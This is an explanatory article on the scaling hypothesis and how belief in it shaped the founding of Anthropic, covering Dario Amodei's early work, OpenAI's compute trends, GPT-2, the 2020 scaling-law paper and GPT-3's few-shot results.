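# Belief in the scaling hypothesis and the founding of Anthropic

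## What was the scaling hypothesis, and who founded Anthropic?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven people from OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. Several of them had worked there on GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, and on studies of how such models improve as they grow. The idea behind that work is the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making models larger and training them on more data with more compute (the amount of calculation used in training) will keep producing more general and capable systems.

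The founders have tied the company to this idea. In a July 2023 interview, published as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), chief executive Dario Amodei named two beliefs that his group had held more firmly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as they received more compute. The second was that compute alone would not give a model its values, so someone also had to work on safety.

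### How a language model learns

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the same interview, Amodei estimated that 100,000 tokens correspond to about 75,000 words. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random, and model size is usually measured by how many there are.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe training as a loop. The model receives the beginning of a passage, such as "the cat jumped on the", and predicts the next item. A formula compares the prediction with what follows and calculates the loss, a number that is lower for better predictions. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with more text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next item.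 Finally, researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training, since a model might do well on familiar passages just by memorising them.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures a model's performance by its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave a probability of one tenth, and zero if it gave a probability of one.

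The compute needed to train a model depends on the model's size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six floating-point operations (additions and multiplications, abbreviated FLOP) per parameter for each token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction, and roughly four into working out how to adjust the parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern, gives a figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a whole day, so the total is about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

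### The weak and the strong form

People use the phrase "scaling hypothesis" for two claims, one much broader than the other. The weak form is only the claim that loss keeps falling as compute grows, and that it follows a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. A measured regularity of this kind is called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found no departure from the trend at the largest sizes they tried, though they added that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The weak form is easy to test, because it is false if a bigger model's loss does not fall as the curve predicts.

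The strong form of the hypothesis is that scaling leads to human-level systems. In Gwern's version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He presents this as the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human intellect. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define the "strong" version slightly more cautiously, as the claim that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. One could accept that claim and still doubt that scaling ever reaches human level. Gwern also uses "weak" in a different sense, for the view, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece and only then enlarge them.

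Gwern connects a falling loss to intelligence by going through the stages of training, measuring loss in bits per character of text. A program that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to around 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement lowers the loss only slightly, while what the model has to learn gets harder. Always picking the right pronoun for a person, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the difference. People predicting text reach roughly 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the last fraction of a bit between a good model and a person consists of causality, common sense and the ability to follow what other people are thinking, so a model could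 close the gap only by acquiring them.

This is a good argument about what a sufficiently low loss would mean, but it does not show that anyone can reach one. The necessary text might not exist, the models might have to be impossibly large, or their design might stop improving well short of the goal. Gwern concedes that the argument had never convinced him by itself. GPT-3's performance persuaded him, and even then he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers which abilities would appear at that size.

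Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make the last point their main objection. A hypothesis that promises new abilities without specifying which ones or when cannot fail a test, because its defenders can always ask for a larger model. Dario Amodei, who supported the hypothesis, described the same unpredictability in a March 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He said that each doubling of a model's size lowers the loss by a similar small amount, but a model with five billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets the sum right 70 or 80 percent of the time. The smooth fall in loss did not predict this change. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models and appears, seemingly abruptly, in larger ones.

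A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, relies on the same gap between lower loss and greater ability. It treats continued improvement in the loss as only the first step in the enthusiasts' case, and predicts that larger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was not. That prediction has held up poorly, but the essay is right to separate the steps, which Anthropic's own statements tend to blur. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that research on scaling laws demonstrates general improvements in capabilities, and that simple extrapolation points to systems that might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. The 2020 scaling laws are formulas for the loss, so applying them to intellectual tasks requires a further premise. Anthropic did acknowledge in the same document that its whole picture might be wrong.

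The strong form of the scaling hypothesis may be too vague to be of much use to a philosopher of science, but Anthropic's founders only needed it to be likely enough to act on when deciding whether to start a company.

### OpenAI and the seven founders

OpenAI was a small nonprofit when Dario Amodei joined it in 2016. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares* counts Tom Brown, who arrived the same year, among OpenAI's first twenty employees. Amodei ran the safety team and, according to The New Indian Express, a team that studied scaling laws. In a video Anthropic published years later, one of the co-founders recalled that the scaling research had been part of the safety team's work, because its members thought forecasts of AI progress would help make others take safety seriously. That account is convenient for Anthropic, which presents scaling and safety as inseparable.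 Kaplan and colleagues do not mention safety in the introduction to their 2020 paper, but technical papers seldom give such motives, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

By 2020 OpenAI had also changed its corporate form. Gwern attributed this to the cost of scaling, since OpenAI had neither a large endowment nor a patron like Google. He saw OpenAI as betting, like a startup, on a truth that its richer rivals did not accept. He wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way "Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI did. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper with Amodei but did not co-found Anthropic.

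Those founders are the seven people in the table. The same seven names appear in press reports on the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing, including International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mint, The New Indian Express and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) together describe what most of the seven did at OpenAI. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

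| Founder | Position at OpenAI | Signed the scaling-law paper | Signed the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Joined in 2016; head of the safety team, vice president of research | Yes | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei | Joined in 2018; engineering manager and vice president of people, later vice president of safety and policy | No | No |
| Tom Brown | Technical staff in 2016; returned from Google in 2018 as research engineering lead | Yes | Yes |
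| Jack Clark | Joined in 2016 in strategy and communications; later policy director | No | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant, and professor at Johns Hopkins University | Yes | Yes |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher; led the scaling-law study with Kaplan | Yes | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Joined in 2018 from Google Brain; technical staff | No | No |

Authorship is a poor guide to who left. The scaling-law paper had ten authors, six of whom are not among the founders, and the GPT-3 paper had 31, of whom 26 are not. Daniela Amodei and Olah are founders but are not authors on either paper. Daniela Amodei had come from the payments company Stripe and managed people and teams. Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a trained network. The list of seven founders understates how many people moved, since Daniela Amodei said in the 2022 podcast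 that most of Anthropic's employees had worked together before.

Members of the group also had personal ties that predated the scaling laws by years. The New Indian Express, relying on the New York Times, reports that Kaplan and Olah had shared a house with the Amodei siblings, and that Dario had once tutored Olah in mathematics. Clark was a technology journalist when he met Dario Amodei at a conference in 2015. In the conversation Anthropic filmed, Olah recalled sitting next to Dario Amodei at Google Brain, where Olah also worked with Brown.

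### From GPT-1 to Claude

The events themselves fit into five years. The parameter counts for the GPT models come from Brown and colleagues.

- 2018: OpenAI publishes its first GPT model, now known as GPT-1, with about 100 million parameters.
- 2019: GPT-2 follows, with 1.5 billion.
- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors publish the scaling-law paper.
- 28 May 2020: The GPT-3 paper appears, describing a model with 175 billion parameters. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, remembers "much scoffing" at the cost of a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.
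- December 2020: The seven leave OpenAI.
- Early 2021: They found Anthropic.
- Spring 2022: Anthropic trains the first version of Claude and keeps it for safety research.
- March 2023: Anthropic releases Claude.

Sources differ slightly on the middle of this list. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) dates the founding to January 2021, Observer dates it to February, and Daniela Amodei, in March 2022, dated it to "the beginning of 2021". Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, has all seven leaving OpenAI in 2020, but Mint has Brown leaving in 2021. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) dates the release of Claude to March 2023, with the software company Notion among the early partners, but according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t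 destroy humanity*, only users whom Anthropic had approved could try that first version. The general public first got access with Claude 2, on 11 July 2023.

The researchers discovered the scaling laws, confirmed them with GPT-3 and left OpenAI within the year. Their belief in scaling cannot by itself explain their departure, because OpenAI had made the same bet, and Sutskever, who believed in it as firmly as anyone, was not one of the seven who left. In his 2023 account, Dario Amodei cited both this belief and a belief about safety, and added that the members of the group trusted each other and wanted to work together. Fortune (2025) instead emphasises a worry that OpenAI was favouring commercial products over safety research.

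Much of the testimony also came after the founding, from people with a stake in the company. The March 2022 podcast dates from a year after the founding, and by November 2026 Anthropic and its shareholders were seeking to raise up to $64.4 billion from the public. Belief in scaling could still explain why these people thought the matter urgent in 2020, and why they set up a company that trains large models rather than a small research institute, which would have been far cheaper. How much of the founding it explains is still an open question.

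## What persuaded the future founders before the scaling laws were published?

Most of the testimony about this period comes from Dario Amodei, who described in several interviews between 2023 and 2026 how he came to believe in scaling. Parts of his account can be checked against a few documents from the time.

### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei, who had trained in physics and biophysics, entered AI in late 2014 when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu. The group wanted to build the best speech recognition system it could, and it had plenty of recordings and GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he began with the simplest experiments he could think of. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer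 and gave it more data, and the results improved consistently. He called this beginner's luck, since an academic under pressure to invent something new would have had little reason to try such simple experiments.

Amodei admitted in Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview from late 2024, that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". The group did publish measurements, however. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a system that turned recordings into text with a single network, where older systems had chained together many separately engineered parts. (The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so Amodei's place at the front doesn't show his share of the work.) In one experiment, the researchers trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of their English recordings and measured its word error rate, roughly the percentage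 of words it got wrong.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues concluded that the error follows a power law and falls by about 40 percent for each tenfold increase in data. Their figures fit that only roughly, since on ordinary recordings the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent. The gains slowed perhaps partly because the size of the network was fixed. When the researchers enlarged the network instead, from 18 million parameters to 100 million, the error fell from 10.59 to 7.78 percent, and networks of intermediate size had errors between those two figures.

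The paper gives weaker support to the idea that clever design does not matter. When the researchers replaced the simple recurrent units in the shallowest of their 38-million-parameter networks with gated units, which retain information for longer, the error fell from 14.40 to 10.53 percent. Making a network more than five times larger had given about the same proportional gain. At 100 million parameters the advantage of gated units disappeared, and a network of simple units did slightly better, though it also had more layers. A reader already inclined to believe in scale could take this as a sign that such refinements matter less as networks grow.

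Amodei at first assumed that the pattern was specific to speech recognition. He told Patel that he changed his mind partly because of Ilya Sutskever, whom he met just before OpenAI started and who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that a network would improve at almost anything if researchers gave it good data and enough room and avoided numerical mistakes. Over the next few years he looked for the pattern elsewhere, and says he found it in robotics and in Dota 2, a video game that OpenAI trained software to play. Many people thought robotics was a counterexample, but Amodei answered that robot data is hard to collect and that the pattern held within the data available. He may well have been right, but this answer made his belief hard to refute, because any failure could be blamed on a shortage of data.

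*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017) provided better evidence that the pattern was general. It was a large study of machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and in all four fields the error fell as a power law as the training data grew. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not appear to make it steeper, so a better design gave a one-off improvement while more data kept reducing the error. Amodei dates his conviction to sometime between 2014 and 2017, so the study probably confirmed what he already thought.

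### The Big Blob of Compute

In 2017 Amodei set out his view for his colleagues at OpenAI in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The journalist Kevin Roose quotes several passages from it in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* and says it has never been published outside the company. The rest is known only from Amodei's later accounts. The date is slightly uncertain, because Roose places the document before GPT-1, while Amodei remembers that GPT-1 "had just come out". Amodei also says he saw GPT-1's results in 2017, but OpenAI did not publish the model until 2018, so he may be thinking of its circulation inside the company.

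In the passages that Roose quotes, Amodei argued that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a large amount of computing capacity with very little built-in structure, which training then shapes. He compared the process to making a snowflake. Nobody can assemble one from slivers of ice, but snowflakes will form if someone puts enough water vapour in a large enough chamber, sets the temperature and pressure correctly and waits.

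Amodei went through the ingredients from memory in a second interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in February 2026. He thought there had been seven:

1. **Raw compute.**
2. **The quantity of data.**
3. **The quality and breadth of the data.** A model trained on a narrow kind of material does not carry what it learns over to other kinds.
4. **The length of training.**
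5. **An objective that can keep scaling**, meaning a goal for training that still leaves something to learn however good the model gets. Predicting the next word is one. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds.
6. **Normalisation**, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range.
7. **Conditioning**, a closely related matter of numerical stability. Amodei described the last two together, as ways to let the compute flow smoothly.

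By his account, everything else "doesn't matter very much", including clever techniques and the feeling that each new problem needs a new method. His list from memory omits model size, although the chamber in the snowflake passage stands for the parameters. He may have counted size as part of compute.

This list leaves more room for cleverness than its tone suggests, because somebody has to find an objective that scales and a network that stays stable when it is very large. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the older recurrent networks would have improved at a different rate from the transformer, the design used in the GPT models, because a transformer can look far back in a text. So the hypothesis is best read as advice to remove whatever stops a general method from growing, rather than build knowledge of the task into the system by hand.

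The document also included a view on safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, favoured an approach closer to computer security, with elaborate protocols to keep a system under control. According to Roose, Amodei considered this micromanagement and thought it would be better to get the general conditions of training right and let the model work out what was safe. If a model is like a snowflake, whose shape can be influenced only through the conditions in which it forms, then training is the main way to influence the model's behaviour.

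Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a better-known version of the argument in a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, and general methods that could use more compute had overtaken those programs. Amodei has called the two hypotheses basically the same, but Sutton's is about which kinds of method win in the long run, while Amodei's is closer to a training recipe, with quantities and a warning about numerical stability.

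Someone can agree with Sutton without believing in language models. Patel suggested to Amodei that Sutton might object to them because a system that could really learn would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to master a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that this was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any person reads. But he guessed that it would not matter in practice, because a trained model adapts quickly to new material it is given.

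Sutskever had reached his conviction separately. If any one person established the ethos of scaling at OpenAI, it was Sutskever, according to the journalist Karen Hao (2026) in *Ciemna strona OpenAI. Historia wzlotów i upadków Sama Altmana*, an extract from the Polish edition of her book. Amodei does not really dispute this, and told Fridman that Sutskever might have been the first to hold such views. Roose gives Amodei more credit, suggesting that the 2017 document may have started the AI race. Several early employees told Roose that the document changed their minds, but OpenAI would probably have pursued scaling to some extent without it, because its chief scientist already believed in scale.

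### How fast was compute growing?

If compute is the main ingredient, it matters how much of it researchers will have. Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez tried to measure this in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May of that year. They estimated the compute behind well-known results since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. A year contains about 3.5 such periods, so the yearly factor is 2<sup>12/3.4</sup>, or about 11.5. Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, doubles every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, as a quotation in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* shows. That would make the yearly factor 10.8.)

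The post's main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition network to a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, and shows a 300,000-fold increase in training compute. Where a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a trend this steep.

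Faster chips explained less of the growth than researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Budgets would therefore limit how long the trend could last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long the growth could remain affordable. The largest runs in the post used hardware worth a few million dollars. By a rough estimate from its figures, five more years of growth at tenfold a year, without cheaper chips, would have required hardware worth a few hundred billion dollars, when the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on all computer hardware.

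The trend broke much sooner, almost as soon as the post appeared. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. This weakened the case for language models less than one might expect, because they had started out using so little compute. Amodei recalled to Fridman that one to eight GPUs were enough to train the models of GPT-1's day. Language models could therefore grow enormously just by catching up with the compute already used for Go. OpenAI estimated that Deep Speech 2 took about 0.3 petaflop/s-days to train, and by that measure GPT-3 took roughly 12,000 times as much.

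An appendix to the post lists important results that needed very little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which the whole GPT series depends. The model in the paper was trained with 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than a third of the amount used for Deep Speech 2.

Amodei and Hernandez also wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use. The introduction to the 2020 scaling-law paper may not mention safety, but this earlier statement matters for judging the founders' later testimony because Amodei publicly linked scaling to safety in 2018, long before he had a company to promote.

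### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Amodei became interested in language because of his colleague Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1. Amodei already thought that next-word prediction was an unusually rich objective. A model has to do arithmetic to finish the sentence "two plus two equals", and it has to keep track of a character's beliefs to continue a story in which Mary puts something in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away. GPT-1 supported this view experimentally. After learning to predict text, it could learn other tasks with a little fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. Amodei described this to Patel as "halfway to everywhere".

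GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text. In 2026, Amodei recalled it as about a billion words of literary text, mostly fan fiction. Getting better at predicting that kind of text did not help much with other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and made the model more than ten times larger. According to Amodei, the model only began to generalise once its training text covered something like the whole range of the internet.

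The most striking change was that GPT-2 could attempt tasks it had not been trained to do. For example, in a 2023 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Amodei described giving the model five English sentences with their French translations, followed by a sixth sentence in English. GPT-2 translated the sixth sentence into French, though the translation was terrible, almost worse than replacing each word using a dictionary.

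His other example, which he gave to Patel, was about house prices. He would type in a list of houses' floor areas and prices, leaving the last price blank. For example, if 1,000 square feet went with $300,000 and 1,500 with $450,000, a sensible price for 2,000 would be $600,000. The model completed the pattern, though he described its performance as "not great". It was doing a crude linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data, on a list it had never seen. Amodei did not say how often the model got such lists right, so the anecdote explains what impressed him but is not a test of the model's ability.

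GPT-2 also did not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had changed both the size of the model and the breadth of its data. Amodei gives much of the credit to the breadth. That fits the 2017 document, in which both are ingredients, but it leaves open how much a larger model would have improved if trained on the same fiction as GPT-1.

He has also given different accounts of the decisive moment. He told Fridman it was GPT-1 and told a16z it was GPT-2. Perhaps GPT-1 showed him which field to scale in and GPT-2 showed him that the approach worked. He also seems to have described himself as more certain than he was. He told a16z that scaling up next-word prediction "just absolutely has to work", but he later said that in 2019 he had given it only even odds.

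### A model that could take human feedback

Amodei's safety team had its own reason to want a stronger language model. In 2017 Amodei, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and others had published a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A separate model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and its predictions become the reward used to train the system. The researchers used RLHF to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. The method worked with human feedback on less than one percent of the system's interactions.

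Backflips have little to do with human values, however, so Amodei wanted to try the method on something people could talk to. GPT-1 was not good enough. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". So he worked with Radford, who assembled a larger and more varied collection of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of bigger models, ending with the full-size GPT-2.

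Amodei gave this explanation while he still worked at OpenAI, so it is stronger evidence of his motives than anything he has said as the head of a rival, but it does not show that safety was his only motive. A model that can discuss human values can also answer customers' questions, and building it takes the same work either way. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse, which was an early sign that a model built for one purpose could be used for others.

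### Rival bets and doubters

Language was one of several projects at OpenAI, which was also using reinforcement learning to train a system to play Dota 2 and had a robotics team teaching a mechanical hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Elsewhere, researchers treated reasoning as a separate problem that language models would not solve. Many of the people behind these projects doubted that a system could become generally intelligent from text alone, without acting in a world. They did not necessarily doubt scale, since the Dota system was itself trained at large scale.

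Practical matters helped decide the contest in favor of language. The robotic hand kept breaking down and robot data stayed scarce, whereas the internet held trillions of words that could be collected without running experiments. Funding was another reason to favor language. Hao reports that Bill Gates, the last holdout over Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI, cared little for the video game or the robotic hand and wanted a system that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a group of OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and he softened enough for the deal to go ahead.

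In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei recalled that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe in scaling at all in 2019, and that he and his allies had to argue the case for it to OpenAI's leadership. Gwern, who later became one of the hypothesis's best-known advocates, was surprised that a model much larger than GPT-2 did not run into diminishing returns. Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky had argued that such a system might learn syntax but never meaning. Others accepted that it could write a coherent sentence but doubted that it could write a coherent paragraph. Amodei told Fridman that when he first heard these objections, he assumed the experts were probably right and he was wrong.

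GPT-2 could not settle the argument, because enthusiasts and sceptics could both see its bad French translations as support for their views. The power laws of 2017 were stronger evidence, but they related error to the amount of training data, so OpenAI could not use them to predict how much better a language model would become if trained with a hundred times as much compute.

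## What did the scaling laws and GPT-3 show?

By January 2020, when the scaling-law paper appeared, OpenAI had a formula relating a language model's loss to its scale. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models of very different sizes and measured how the loss depended on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute. Brown helped write the code for the transformers, and Dario Amodei, according to the paper's list of contributions, "provided guidance throughout the project".

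### The experiment

The researchers trained their models on an enlarged version of the web page collection used to train GPT-2. The collection had 23 billion tokens, of which they kept 660 million for testing. Their smallest model had 768 parameters, and their largest had 1.5 billion, about the same as GPT-2. They also varied the amount of training text, from 22 million tokens up to the whole collection.

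Kaplan and colleagues kept most other training settings fixed. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps. At each step the model processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens and the learning algorithm adjusted the parameters once, so the run covered about 131 billion tokens, or the whole collection nearly six times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose during the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero. They left the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts because the results formed a cleaner line without them. Later researchers traced a large error in the paper's results to details like these.

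The shape of the network mattered very little. A wide model with six layers had a loss within 3 percent of a narrower model's with 48 layers and about as many parameters. The type of network did matter, since LSTMs, an older recurrent design, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones. Amodei had bet on roughly this pattern in his 2017 document.

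Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike their training data. The loss on this text was somewhat higher, but as the models grew, it fell in parallel with the loss on web text. The improvement therefore did not come only from learning the patterns of one collection of web pages.

### Three power laws

The main results are three formulas for the loss, *L*. The percentages in the table follow from the exponents.

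| Quantity that increases | Formula for the loss | Fall in loss when it grows 10 times | Fall when it grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup> | 16% | 41% |
| Training tokens, *D* | *L* = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *D*)<sup>0.095</sup> | 20% | 48% |
| Compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days | *L* = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup> | 11% | 29% |

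Each formula applies only when nothing else limits the model's performance. The parameter formula applies to models trained fully on plenty of text. The token formula applies to large models whose training stops once the loss on the test text no longer falls. The compute formula applies when the model is the best size for each compute budget and is trained with small batches. The large constants in the formulas depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

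For a budget of one petaflop/s-day, the compute formula predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>0.05</sup>, or about 2.66. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.891, so ten times the compute gives 2.37 and a thousand times gives 1.88. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 7 percent at the first budget, 9 percent at the second and 15 percent at the third. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2<sup>20</sup>).

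Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that these are steeply diminishing returns. But the regularity of the result made it very attractive to people who already believed in scale. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models cheaply and estimate how well a very expensive one would perform before paying for it.

### Big models or big data?

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that, to get the lowest loss, model size should grow as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the amount of text as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>, where *C* is compute. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

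This advice seems to conflict with the table, where extra text lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They also concluded that most researchers trained their models for too long, and recommended stopping while the loss was still about 10 percent above its final level. The usual practice was to stop at about 2 percent. Stopping earlier required a model 2.7 times larger to reach the same loss, but used 65 percent less compute.

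"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its formulas would contradict each other at large enough scale. If the amount of training text grows as slowly as the paper advised, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the token formula allows. The paper put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and argued that the laws must break down at or before that point. It described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but within months GPT-3 used about a third of that compute. In hindsight, the contradiction suggests that the paper recommended too little text.

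### The decision to train GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper presents the model partly as a test of the scaling laws. Brown and colleagues noted that loss had improved smoothly with size. They reasoned that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples might improve with size too, because it requires a model to store many skills in its parameters. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest took several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with tens for GPT-2.

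Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

Brown and colleagues wrote that the scaling-law analysis led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Even so, GPT-3 was smaller and trained on more tokens than that analysis recommended. The formulas in the appendix to the January 2020 scaling-law paper imply that the best use of GPT-3's compute was a model of between 300 and 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, trained on well under 200 billion tokens.

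GPT-3 was still a huge jump from GPT-2, and people at OpenAI disagreed about whether to make it. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 of the new GPUs that Microsoft was providing, while some colleagues argued for gradual steps. Brown and colleagues wrote only that they trained the models on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so the final run may have used fewer chips than Amodei wanted. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, some people credit him with pioneering the GPT-3 project.

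The scaling laws strengthened the case for a large step, because they implied that an intermediate-sized model would perform about as predicted and teach OpenAI little. But Kaplan and colleagues had admitted in their paper that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and so no good way to tell where they would stop holding. Those who preferred gradual steps could reasonably have cited the same paper.

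### Few-shot prompting

GPT-2 had shown hints of being able to continue a pattern of worked examples, and Brown and colleagues studied this ability systematically. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model some solved examples of a task, usually between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. For addition, the prompt lists sums with their answers, then a sum without one. All of this has to fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can read at once. The model's parameters do not change, so whatever it picks up from the examples does not carry over to the next prompt.

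One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, needed thousands of labelled examples and produced a separate version of the model for each task. A model that needed only a handful of examples in its prompt would be far more general in practice, even if it did each task slightly worse.

In the few-shot results, model size made a large difference to some tasks and a small one to others. The news test also used prompts with example articles.

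| Test | Model with 13 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half correct | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% |
| Readers' accuracy at telling generated news articles from human ones | 55% | 52% |

Arithmetic is the most striking case, because adding takes more than knowing which words go together. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. The search covered only two ways of writing each sum, so GPT-3 could have memorised sums written in other ways, but the result makes wholesale copying unlikely.

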